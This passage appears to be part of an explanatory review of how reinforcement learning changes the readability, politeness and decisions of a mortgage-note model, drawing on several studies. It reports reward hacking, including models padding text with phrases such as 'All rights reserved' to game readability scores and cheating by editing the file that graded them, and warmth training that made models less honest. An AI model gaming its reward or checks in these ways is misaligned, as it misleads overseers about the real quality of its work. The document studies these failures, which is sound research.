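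Another calculation avoids this assumption. Under selection, the right notes about a given loan keep their average grade, and so do the wrong ones, so the loan's average changes only because right notes become more common. Accuracy rose by 20.8 percentage points, so for selection to produce a shift of 2.5 grades, right notes would have to be 2.5/0.208 = 12 grades harder to read, on average, than wrong notes about the same loans. This is close to impossible, because all the raw model's notes fell between grades 0 and 13.4. The model was also already 71.7% accurate when the correctness stage began. If it was still writing at grade 6.9 then, the gap would have to be 20 grades.

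Selection therefore looks far too weak to be the main cause, although some of the shift may be due to the difference in temperature rather than to training. Cheng and colleagues could measure the effect of selection without training anything. They could sample 64 notes per loan from the supervised fine-tuned model, keep the ones with the right decision, and average their grades for each loan. Selection would not explain any drift beyond that average.

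### Shared weights: an update changes more than the rewarded text

A language model computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so an update that makes one text more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including texts that never came up in training. The selection formula leaves out this effect because it treats the model as if it stored a separate probability for each possible text.

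After a small training step, the log probability of any text z changes by roughly

η × Σⱼ Aⱼ × ( ∇log P(yⱼ) · ∇log P(z) )

Here η is the step size, the yⱼ are the sampled answers, and Aⱼ is each answer's advantage. The gradient ∇log P(z) is the direction of weight change that raises the probability of z fastest. The product of two gradients is large when two texts depend on the weights in similar ways. If an update reinforces "income is insufficient to support the obligation", other formal sentences will probably become more likely too, even in notes about loans that the model already decided correctly.

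This removes the limit on selection, because the relative odds of right answers are no longer fixed. It also suggests a specific cause in the mortgage experiment. The training prompts alternated between notes to officers and notes to applicants, and one adapter handled both. Cheng and colleagues chose this design to keep the decision from depending on the audience. They attached the adapter to parts of the model that process every token, so no part of the adapter was reserved for the verdict.

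The officer's prompt asked for a concise justification for an expert. After training, the officer's note on the Ohio loan cited ability-to-repay and debt-to-income guidelines and the lack of verified offsets. Reinforcing notes like that one may also have made such language more likely in letters to applicants, which would explain why the letters became both harder to read and less polite. Cheng and colleagues could test this by training a second adapter on applicant prompts only. The drift should shrink if training on the officer's prompts contributed to it.

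Clark and colleagues' small model showed this kind of spread when it dropped "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, although in that case the habit came from a penalty on every token.

Chance effects can also build up in shared weights. When Clark and colleagues did not penalize length, both wordings earned the same reward, so selection should not have changed the wording. Without a KL penalty, it still drifted, in a direction that depended on the random seed. In a small group of answers, one wording will happen to appear in more of the correct ones, just as "Thank you" happened to do worse in the Ohio example. The update reinforces that wording, so the next group contains more of it, and nothing counteracts the drift.

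### Imitation: the style may come from the teacher

Copying GPT-5's notes could have caused the shift before the correctness stage began. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the KL divergence between the teacher's text and the model's, so a model that fits the examples well ends up with the teacher's average reading grade, however easy its own notes were to read before. The limit on selection doesn't apply, because imitation can add sentences that the raw model would almost never have written.

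With the applicant's prompt, GPT-5, the teacher, made the right decision on only 67.9% of the test loans. If it did about as well on the training loans, roughly a third of its example notes were second attempts, written after it learned that its first verdict was wrong. GPT-5 may rely more on technical grounds when it has to justify a verdict it did not reach by itself. This is a guess, but Cheng and colleagues have the notes and could compare first and second attempts.

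If imitation explains the change, the grade should already be above 9 after supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-5's own notes should have about the same grade. Copying a single writer would also explain why the grades vary less after training, but so would always choosing the most likely token.

As a general explanation it fails, because the solutions of Kirchner and colleagues' model became unintelligible during the reinforcement learning itself.

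### Competition: quality that earns nothing gives way

Economists have long studied workers who neglect whatever their pay does not depend on. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that AI can show similar neglect. In their model, a robot acts for a human who cares about several attributes of the world. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing all of them indefinitely. The robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as the resource limit allows.

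Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could earn more by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the process would not have settled.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. None of the four quantities can go below 0, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. If all four start at 5, their total value is 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality will push those two to 7.07 each and the others to 0. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

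The second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete reward eventually leaves the human arbitrarily badly off if two conditions hold. First, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one of the attributes the reward omits must be able to fall far enough.

The reward for a mortgage note ignores courtesy and plain wording, but both can take up limited space. An answer could have at most 1,024 tokens, including the private reasoning. A model that ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict presumably received no reward, so a long courtesy could in principle make it lose the reward.

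I don't think the assumptions fit well beyond that. Ten tokens of thanks use 1% of the limit, so they matter only in answers that nearly reach it. Plain wording may not take more words, since the plain and formal refusals we scored earlier both had 12. The theorem also needs a reward that can always rise a little further when the robot gives something up. A correctness reward stops at 1, and once the model reliably makes the right decision, dropping a "thank you" doesn't raise the reward. The strong conclusion also fails, because politeness density can't go below zero and a curt letter does limited harm.

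The data don't look like the end state described in the first theorem either. After the correctness stage, every note still contained some politeness markers. The model may have been far from the end of the process, since its accuracy was still below that of gradient boosting.

Competition for space would also make text shorter, but Kirchner and colleagues' model wrote longer and longer solutions until it hit the length limit. The theory fits Clark and colleagues' results with a length penalty much better. The optional "that" used a token without adding to the reward, and without a KL penalty it almost disappeared, as the theorem predicts.

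Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm disappears if the robot must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, because any gain in reward is then a real gain. Trainers could test for this kind of harm by holding the style of the notes fixed. If accuracy rose just as much, courtesy and accuracy were not competing. A simpler test is to raise the token limit and see whether the drift gets smaller.

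### A reader that isn't human

During training with a correctness reward, a program checks the final answer and nobody reads the rest of the text. In other kinds of training, a second AI model reads the whole text and influences the reward. No person has to understand the text in either case, so the model isn't penalized for writing in ways that only models can follow.

On September 23, 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer responsible for fine-tuning Claude, answered the question of why Opus 4.6 had been the last Claude model to write well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that Anthropic had focused more on mathematics and code in later models and had trained them heavily in writing technical explanations for other AI models. Kernion called this training the main reason for Claude's peculiar writing style, known as "Claudeish".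 Language models can hold far more in working memory than people can and pick up subtler information, so text that suits them seems too dense to human readers.

Kernion traced the problem to the rewards. Some favor text that models understand well, and others favor text that people find easy to read. The more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward short, readable explanations to compensate. He thought that Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5, but did not say that Opus 5.5 wrote better than Opus 4.6.

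Kernion knows how Anthropic trained these models, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But IT之家 reports no experiment supporting it, and he gave it the day after Anthropic launched the model he was praising (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

Outside measurements support the claim that the writing changed. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*, reports an analysis by Arena, a platform that compares models' answers. The average sentence shrank from 12.14 words in Opus 5 to 10.03 in Opus 5.5, which would lower the readability grade by about 0.8 if word length stayed the same. Answers grew from about 453 words to 481. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, describes a study of articles on 9,974 topics by Graphite, a marketing agency. Opus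 5.5's choice of words was 19% closer to that of human writers than Opus 5's was, by a measure of how differently two collections of text use words. These figures fit Kernion's description of the result, but they don't show whether writing for other models was the cause.

In Kernion's account, the reward does depend on wording, because the score is affected by how well another model, rather than a person, understands an explanation. Clark and colleagues propose that training rewards models for solving problems in few tokens, which requires no reader. Both lead to dense text, but researchers could tell them apart by giving the same passages to people and to models and asking questions about the content. If Kernion is right, training should make the text harder for people but no harder for models. Rewarding short solutions alone could make it harder for both.

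In the mortgage experiment, no second model graded the notes, but the model wrote its verdict after them, so their wording could have affected the verdict. Notes full of underwriting terms may have led the model to the right verdict as often as plain notes would have, or more often. To test this, Cheng and colleagues could replace each note with a plain paraphrase just before the verdict. If the verdicts stay the same, the wording didn't affect them. I think that result is more likely, because the model could still see the whole loan file and its own reasoning.

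### Telling the explanations apart

For the mortgage notes, a few checks would separate the explanations:

| Check | Selection | Shared weights | Imitation | Competition | Model as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the grade rise? | As accuracy rises | During reward training | Before any reward | When answers reach the token limit | During reward training |
| Do right notes about the same loan change in the correctness stage? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
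| What happens with shuffled rewards? | No consistent shift | A shift whose direction may depend on the seed | No further shift | No consistent shift | No consistent shift |
| What happens with a higher token limit? | The same shift | The same shift | The same shift | A smaller shift | The same shift |

The first check takes the least effort. If the grade rose during the correctness stage, the second check is the most useful, because it would either rule out selection or leave selection and temperature as the only remaining explanations.

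Training may affect readability and politeness differently. Competition for space gives the model a reason to drop courtesies but hardly any reason to use longer words. A model that writes for other models may write dense sentences and still say "thank you". Imitation could raise or lower either score, depending on GPT-5's habits. Of the mechanisms above, only the leak of officer language into applicant notes gives a clear reason to expect both to get worse.

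The two scores are also linked by the way they are calculated. The formal refusal that we scored earlier has a grade of 14.7. Adding "Thank you for applying." to the front lowers the grade to 11.1, because the extra sentence is short and its words are easy. A model that stopped thanking people would therefore score as less polite and several grades harder to read, even if it explained the decision the same way. Longer explanations in plain words would lower the politeness density but leave the grade unchanged or even improve it.

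There is a little evidence from current models that text can be easy to read and still have a poor tone. In *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, micjm (2026) had an automated judge compare final messages from about 3,000 head-to-head contests between AI agents and pick the more condescending side. The judge rated Opus 5.5 the most condescending of 12 models, two months after measurements showed it writing shorter sentences than Opus 5. This is one blogger's test with one judge, and condescension is not the same as a lack of politeness markers. The test also compares Opus 5.5 with its rivals, so it can't show that the model's tone got worse as its sentences got shorter.

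Cheng and colleagues could score the readability of the mortgage notes twice, once on the whole note and once without the courtesy sentences. If the rise of two and a half grades disappears in the second score, it came mostly from the loss of those sentences. If it remains, the explanations themselves became harder to read, and the loss of politeness has to be explained separately.

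## Correcting the drift with a second round of training

Cheng and colleagues reversed the drift in both scores with a second round of reinforcement learning, the tone stage. This round also made the model approve many more applicants, although its overall accuracy barely changed.

### A reward for tone

The tone stage used 1,000 loan files and took about two hours, a fifteenth of the time the correctness stage took. Every prompt asked for a note to the applicant. As before, lenders had refused half of the training loans.

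Cheng and colleagues added a second adapter to the model to adjust its tone. They trained only this adapter, keeping the correctness adapter switched on with its weights frozen. The lender switches the tone adapter off when writing to a loan officer.

The reward for each answer has two parts:

tone reward = (1 if the readability grade is at most 8, otherwise 0) + min(1, 4 × politeness density)

The readability part of the reward is either 0 or 1. The politeness part grows with the density but is capped at 0.25, because Cheng and colleagues wanted polite notes that were not overloaded with stock phrases. It is then multiplied by four so that it also ranges from 0 to 1. The decision does not affect the reward.

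After the correctness stage, a typical note had a grade of 9.4 and a density of 0.169, so its reward was 0 + 4 × 0.169 = 0.68. A typical note from the final model had a grade of 6 and a density of 0.223, so its reward was 1 + 4 × 0.223 = 1.89. Meeting the grade limit added a full point, while the rise in politeness added only 0.22, so the reward gave the model a much stronger incentive to improve readability.

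### Readability and politeness after the tone stage

These are the scores of the notes to applicants:

| Score | Raw model | After the correctness stage | After the tone stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability grade, mean | 6.866 | 9.374 | 5.952 |
| Readability grade, median | 6.981 | 9.272 | 5.718 |
| Politeness density, mean | 0.223 | 0.169 | 0.223 |
| Politeness density, median | 0.224 | 0.175 | 0.233 |

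After the tone stage, politeness returned to the raw model's average, and the notes were on average almost a grade easier to read than the raw model's. If the grades roughly follow a bell curve, about 97% of the final notes were within the grade 8 limit, compared with 12% before the tone stage. The hardest final note still had a grade of 10.8.

The average fell to grade 6 even though the reward gives no bonus for going below grade 8, probably because the grade level varies from note to note. The final notes had a standard deviation of about 1.1 grades. With that spread, about 18% of notes would exceed the limit if the average were grade 7, but only about 3% would if it were grade 6. The model therefore earns more reward when its average is well below the limit.

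### More approvals

Cheng and colleagues report that the measures of decision quality "remain essentially unchanged" after the tone stage. For applicants, accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 82.5%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.893. But precision, the share of the model's approvals that the lender had also approved, fell from 0.898 to 0.830. Recall, the share of the lender's approvals that the model also approved, rose from 0.889 to 0.967.

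The following calculation does not appear in the paper, but it uses only the paper's figures. Let a be the share of test loans that lenders approved, P the precision and R the recall. As shares of all test loans, the model then makes:

- right approvals: R × a
- approvals in total: R × a / P, because a share P of them are right
- wrong approvals: R × a / P − R × a
- wrong denials: a − R × a

The wrong approvals and wrong denials together are the model's errors, which equal 1 − accuracy. Solving for a gives

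a = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

With the figures from after the tone stage, the formula gives 0.175 / (1 − 1.934 + 1.165) = 0.757, so lenders had approved about 75.7% of the test loans. The same formula gives 75.3% to 75.9% for every other model in the paper's results, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

We can now fill in the decisions for every 1,000 test loans, of which lenders approved 757 and denied 243:

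| Lender's decision | Model's decision | After the correctness stage | After the tone stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 673 | 732 |
| Approved | Denied | 84 | 25 |
| Denied | Approved | 76 | 150 |
| Denied | Denied | 167 | 93 |

The model approved 749 of the 1,000 loans before the tone stage and 882 after it. Of the 243 loans that lenders refused, it denied 167 (69%) before the tone stage and 93 (38%) after it. The raw model had denied 59% of them, more than the model did after the tone stage.

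Accuracy hardly changed because the model made 59 more correct approvals but 74 fewer correct denials, a net loss of 15 correct decisions per 1,000 loans. The F1 score for approvals also doesn't reflect the shift because its formula leaves out correct denials. The F1 score for denials fell from 0.68 to 0.52.

Whether the new decisions are worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After the tone stage, the model wrongly refused 59 fewer applicants in every 1,000, but it approved roughly twice as many loans that lenders had turned down. Lenders did not choose this trade and would probably find it unacceptable.

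The extra approvals may also have improved the style scores, if approval notes are easier to read and more polite than denial notes. But given the spread of the scores, this effect can account for at most about half a grade of the 3.4-grade improvement in readability and about a third of the gain in politeness, so most of the change must come from different wording.

#### The officer's version

Cheng and colleagues also tested the tone adapter with the officer's prompt, and the decisions barely changed. Accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.1%. By the same calculation, the share of loans approved rose from 75% to 76%, and the share of refused loans that the model denied fell from 70% to 69%.

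Cheng and colleagues included this test to check that tone training preserves good decisions. But in the proposed system, only applicants receive the version with the tone adapter. The officer's version approves about 75% of files and the applicant's version about 88%, so the two must disagree on at least 13% of files. An officer could read a recommendation to deny a loan while the draft letter congratulates the applicant. Cheng and colleagues had separated the two adapters to keep the decision rule the same for both readers.

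### How a reward for tone can change decisions

Freezing the correctness adapter does not freeze the decisions, because the tone adapter is active from the private reasoning through to the decision.

The tone reward also affects the decision. Cheng and colleagues calculate this reward from the note alone, but GRPO uses it to adjust the probability of the whole answer, as in the correctness stage. If an answer contains a polite, simple note and ends in "Approved", the update makes "Approved" more likely too.

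This would not affect the number of approvals if approval and denial notes earned the same reward, but approvals are probably easier to word simply and politely. A denial note has to give reasons and steps to improve, which usually means writing about debts, income and credit. Here are two invented notes about one loan, scored by counting only "thank you", "appreciate" and "please" as politeness markers:

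| Invented note | Grade | Density | Tone reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank you for applying. We have approved your loan because your income easily covers the payments. Please keep paying your bills on time. | 4.3 | 0.13 | 1.52 |
| Thank you for applying. We have denied your loan because your monthly debt payments are too high compared with your income. Please consider reducing your credit card balances before submitting another application. | 8.9 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

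Both notes use the same courtesies, but the approval receives four times the reward. Suppose the lender refused this loan, and the model writes eight answers, six like the denial and two like the approval. The average reward is 0.66, so each approval has an advantage of +0.86 and each denial −0.29. The update makes approval, the wrong decision, more likely, and the tone stage has no reward for correctness to counteract this.

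This explanation is a hypothesis. The model could also get a higher reward by writing plainer denials, and it probably learned to do so. Once its denials scored as high as its approvals, approving would no longer raise its reward. The model's decisions stayed stable with the officer's prompt, which fits the hypothesis, because the tone stage trained only on the applicant's prompt and the adapter did not learn to approve everyone.

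The drift might also be due to chance. Nothing in the tone stage tied the decisions to their starting point, so they might have drifted in either direction, as the wording did in Clark and colleagues' runs without a length penalty. If several runs with different random seeds all led to more approvals, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A quicker check is to compare the tone rewards of approval and denial notes written before the tone stage. If the rewards are about equal, the hypothesis that the tone reward favors approvals is probably wrong.

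The model might also approve more loans because a friendly note leads it towards "Approved", even if the adapter has no direct effect on that word. To test this, Cheng and colleagues could let the model write its reasoning and note with the tone adapter on, then switch the adapter off for the decision. If approvals stayed near 88%, the text before the decision would be causing the increase. If they fell back to 75%, the adapter must be affecting the decision directly.

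### Accuracy after tone training in other models

Other researchers have found that training a model to sound different can change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reworded the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They fine-tuned five models on these conversations, then tested them on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

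Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. But nearly all the models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

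To test whether warmth or the extra training caused the added errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The change in errors ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise, and the cold models made consistently fewer errors than the warm ones. This is good evidence that warmth caused much of the increase in those two models.

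Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that these declines are blamed too much on warmth. They trained three smaller models, each with about eight billion weights, on 15,870 conversations. One version of the data kept the original replies and another made them all warm. On a test of common misconceptions, training on the original replies lowered scores by 3 to 9 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 2 to 9. They attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

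The two results are compatible if any further training harms small models more. The smallest model that Ibrahim and colleagues used, with eight billion weights, was the only one whose general knowledge score fell. The mortgage model has only four billion weights, so some of the shift in its decisions could have come from further training itself, whatever the reward.

Warmth still seems to affect honesty. Shi and colleagues also trained the three models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests, and most of the losses shrank. But when every reply was warm, all three models became less honest on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it otherwise states. One score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. All three were more honest when the tone varied with the task, such as firm for correcting users and warm for emotional support.

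Shi and colleagues' closest parallel to the tone stage is a small reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded one model mainly for empathy. The model's empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They call this result preliminary because they ran the experiment only once. Neither group studied loan decisions or politeness markers. But an approval is the answer an applicant hopes for, so a friendlier model that approves too often fails in a similar way to one that agrees with its users' mistakes.

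### When the reward is also the test

Cheng and colleagues used the same two formulas to train the model and to judge its notes. The better scores show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that the notes improved, because a model can raise a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, when they trained a small model to rewrite scientific abstracts in plain English. In early tests, they rewarded it only for a low score on a readability formula based on word and sentence length. The model often took the shortcut of cutting an abstract down to a very short summary, sometimes a single sentence.

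They then rewarded common words and short sentences separately, with much less weight on sentence length. The rewritten abstracts were about two grades easier to read than the starting model's. But some now ended with irrelevant phrases such as "(show more)" and "All rights reserved", which lower the average sentence length because they are short.

Adding "All rights reserved." to the formal refusal we scored earlier lowers its grade from 14.7 to 10.9, although the explanation is just as hard to read.

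The endings became more common as training went on. When Wang and colleagues weighted short sentences more heavily, the endings appeared within the first few hundred steps. A KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point but did not prevent them, and an extra reward meant to discourage them had little effect. The researchers eventually chose the version of the model from just before its writing began to deteriorate.

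The mortgage reward is harder to exploit than that, because it gives nothing extra for a grade below 8 or a density above 0.25. But the average note was only 1.4 grades above the limit, and a couple of polite sentences could close that gap. For example, a note of 80 words in five sentences, with 127 syllables, has a grade of 9.4. Adding "Thank you for applying." lowers the grade to 8.6, and then adding "We wish you well." lowers it to 7.7. The note now gets the full point for readability and a little more for politeness, though its explanation hasn't changed.

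The reward also does not measure whether the note explains anything. "Thank you. We said no." has a grade of −2.8 and a density of 0.4, so it gets the maximum reward of 2. The final model probably did not write notes like this, because people rated its notes as clear and useful, but the style scores alone could not have shown that.

Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, call this problem "reward circularity". They trained a program to edit essays by inserting, deleting and replacing words, and rewarded it for better readability, grammar and fluency. They also penalized it for changing the meaning or cutting too much text. Without the penalty for changing the meaning, the program got a better readability score and became a much worse editor:

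| Measure | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| Length compared with the original | 97% | 55% |
| Meaning kept, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Errors corrected successfully | 56.2% | 18.5% |

To avoid circularity, Parkar and colleagues use the reward scores only to check that training is working. They judge the quality of the edits by other measures, including comparisons with human revisions and ratings from three language experts who did not know which system produced each text.

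Newer systems also build such safeguards into the reward. *Right at My Level (2026)* describes a GRPO method that rewards a model for using words its reader is likely to know, keeping the original meaning, and writing coherently. A similar reward for loan notes could favor denials that still give the main reasons.

### What readers thought

The best evidence that the mortgage notes improved comes from human judgments, which were not part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues recruited 110 people online and showed each five loan applications. For each application, participants read a short summary and two notes to the applicant, one from the raw model and one from the final model, in random order. They chose the note they would rather receive and rated both from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The researchers excluded two people who finished too quickly, leaving 536 comparisons.

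The final model's note won 418 of them, or 78%, and it had higher average ratings on every quality:

| Quality | Raw model | Final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.692 | 4.447 | +0.755 |
| Usefulness of the next steps | 3.444 | 4.052 | +0.608 |
| Politeness | 4.124 | 4.586 | +0.462 |
| Reasonableness | 3.764 | 4.216 | +0.452 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.742 | 4.139 | +0.397 |
| Clarity | 3.835 | 4.212 | +0.377 |
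| Fairness | 4.180 | 4.551 | +0.371 |

People clearly preferred the final notes to the raw model's, but we can't tell from the study whether the tone stage was the reason. Nobody rated the notes written after the correctness stage, when the scores were worst. Readers might have preferred those notes to the raw model's too, or might not have noticed the drift.

Politeness markers cannot explain the rise in politeness ratings, since their average density was the same in both models' notes. The ratings may have risen partly because more of the final model's notes contained good news for the applicant. It approved about 88% of the test loans, while the raw model approved about 59%.

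If the rated loans resembled the test loans, and people always preferred an approval to a refusal but otherwise chose at random, the final model would have won 50% + (88% − 59%)/2, or about 65% of the comparisons. It actually won 78%, so a preference for approvals could account for about half of its lead over an even split. The rest probably reflects better notes, although the difference in temperature may also have contributed.

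Cheng and colleagues could separate these effects by asking people to compare notes from before and after the tone stage, using only loans where both versions of the model made the same decision. Any preference would then be about how the notes were written.

Three loan professionals, each with at least 14 years of experience, also compared officer notes from the raw model with those from the model after the correctness stage. Each read notes on ten applications, and they preferred the trained model's note in 24 of 30 cases. The average rating for explaining the decision rose from 2.4 to 3.6, so correctness training seems to have improved the notes for this audience, without any reward for style. But the largest gain, from 2.2 to 3.9, was in how appropriate the decision seemed, so the professionals may also have preferred some notes because they agreed with the verdict.

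## Other ways to keep or restore style, and what they cost

Cheng and colleagues restored the style of their notes after the correctness stage, but this changed which loans the model approved. Developers can also include style in the correctness stage, add several later stages, or keep the answer fixed and have another model do the writing. These methods differ most in whether they prevent the answers from changing when the wording does.

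### During correctness training

#### Rewarding text that could pass for human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train two models side by side. A generator answers each prompt, and a discriminator learns to tell the generator's answers from human ones. Their method, VARL, uses this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × D

Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. For an ideal discriminator, D depends only on how common a kind of text is in human writing and in the model's writing:

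D = human share / (human share + model share)

In one of their experiments, a model trained without the discriminator gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A discriminator that judged stories only by tone would score an ominous story at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and any other story at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. The generator's reward would then be almost four times as high for a story without the ominous tone. Once its stories were ominous as often as human ones, both scores would be 0.5, and avoiding the tone would no longer raise the reward.

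In the experiment closest to the mortgage study, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to repair faulty Python programs, counting a repair as right if the program passed its tests. People usually fix a bug by changing a few tokens, but with only the correctness reward, the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. With VARL, it fixed 65% of the programs, up from 50% before training, and its edits were about as small as people's. Its accuracy was close to that of the model trained with only the correctness reward. Supervised fine-tuning on human fixes also led to small edits, but it did not make the model much more accurate.

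In the story experiment, the model was rewarded when another language model preferred its story to a human one. That preference is a matter of taste, so the result is weaker evidence about rewards for correctness. VARL raised the share of wins from 2% to 22%, slightly less than training on the judge's reward alone did, but its stories were more varied and closer to human ones.

Multiplying the two parts doesn't fully protect accuracy, because the average reward is accuracy times the average D of the right answers. A model that is right 80% of the time with an average D of 0.30 gets an average reward of 0.24, while one that is right 65% of the time with an average D of 0.40 gets 0.26. Training could therefore favor the less accurate model if human-looking text led to more mistakes. This did not happen with the Python programs, but it could happen with loan notes.

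Damani and colleagues also compared VARL with a much simpler method, a KL penalty. On the stories, a stronger penalty kept the writing somewhat closer to human writing but reduced the gain in wins, and even the strongest penalty left the stories further from human writing than VARL did. The gap was wider on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that graded it. At every penalty strength, including zero, the models cheated in more than 96% of answers, compared with 1% for VARL. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty comparing texts token by token, since a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

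When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth during training. Damani and colleagues had to give it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. They say they reduced this kind of instability but did not remove it.

VARL also needs examples of good writing. Lenders have archives of real denial letters, but many of those may be as dense as the notes that need fixing. A model can write the examples instead, as one did for the arithmetic puzzle, but the generator then learns to write like that model.

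#### Scoring surface features with code

Sentence length and punctuation are easy to count, so a short program can compute a reward from them without a discriminator. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tried this while training Qwen3.5-27B to continue passages from novels. The main reward was a language model's score of each continuation against a list of writing criteria. Training on that reward raised these scores but made the sentences much longer.

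| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Criteria only | Criteria and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Variation in sentence length (standard deviation) | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Score on the writing criteria | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

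If syllables per word stayed the same, the extra 13.65 words per sentence would raise the readability grade by 5.3. The code-based reward would undo 2.9 of those grades, and it did not lower the score on the writing criteria.

The program compares twelve features of the model's text with the same features of the author's own continuation. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the human value, and its score then falls linearly up to four standard deviations. The average of the twelve scores multiplies the main reward. Because a feature loses marks for being either too high or too low, a model can't keep earning more by shortening its sentences.

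Because the reward averages twelve features, it puts little pressure on any one of them. Suppose the lowest possible score for a feature is 0 and a text's sentences are two standard deviations too long. That feature scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, which lowers the average by about 0.03, so the text still gets 97% of the maximum reward if the other eleven features score 1. A developer who cares mainly about sentence length would have to give it more weight.

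Li and colleagues describe this as a small study. Their main reward concerned writing quality, so they did not measure any loss of correctness. None of the twelve features measures courtesy. For loan notes, a developer could add politeness density as a feature with a target range, which would stop a model from adding too many thank-yous.

#### Rewarding the right language

Correctness training can also make a model stop using the user's language, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They added two rewards. One required the question, reasoning and answer to be in the same language. The other compared the model's reasoning with its English reasoning on the same problem, to help it transfer its skill from English. With both rewards, the models used the right language almost every time.

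A reward for staying in the user's language has to outweigh what the model gains by switching. In the experiments described earlier, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B rose by 17.1 percentage points as it went from Ukrainian to English. If the switch caused all of that gain, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, staying in Ukrainian must earn at least 0.171 more per answer than switching. The developer would then give up as much as 17.1 points of accuracy for reasoning that Ukrainian speakers can read. The second reward used by Zhang and colleagues is meant to reduce that loss by making the model better at reasoning in the user's language.

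Training on examples before reinforcement learning can set the language a model thinks in. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for Greek with about 118,000 rows of text, but the habit became too strong, and the model complied less than half the time when a user explicitly asked it to think in English. Later reinforcement learning raised compliance by 9.1 points, less than the target they had set in advance.

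#### Mixing personas into the prompts

A persona is a role that the prompt gives to the model, such as a carpenter or a mathematics professor. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *PerMix-RLVR* that correctness training made a model less faithful to its persona. They tried to prevent this by changing only the prompts, putting a randomly chosen persona before each training question. The reward still depended only on the answer.

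Their explanation is a version of the selection effect. If a style s leads to a right answer with probability μ, training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of that style by

1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ

before rescaling the total to 1. Suppose a model writes formally half the time and plainly half the time, and is right 80% of the time in the formal style and 40% in the plain one. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are 6.1 and 3.6, so the formal style's share grows from 50% to 63%. Ordinary training applies this filter only to the styles that the model uses by default. With personas in the prompts, the model also practices being right in styles it would otherwise rarely use.

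Oh and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained every version on the same school arithmetic problems. They tested the models on harder mathematics under 16 personas that had not appeared in training, and on a role-playing test that gives a score from 1 to 5 for how well a model stays in character.

| Training | Accuracy on harder mathematics, average | Accuracy under the worst persona | Staying in character |
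|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 28.6% | 3.19 |
| Correctness reward | 46.8% | 34.0% | 3.06 |
| Correctness reward with mixed personas | 47.1% | 41.0% | 3.41 |
| Examples rewritten in each persona's voice | 37.4% | 24.8% | 3.31 |

Mixing personas did not reduce accuracy, while the rewritten examples reduced it by about five points compared with no training. The formula doesn't explain why the model stayed in character better than before training, since a filter that favors accurate styles should at best preserve the persona's style. Oh and colleagues averaged five test runs per persona, which doesn't show how much the results would differ with a second training run.

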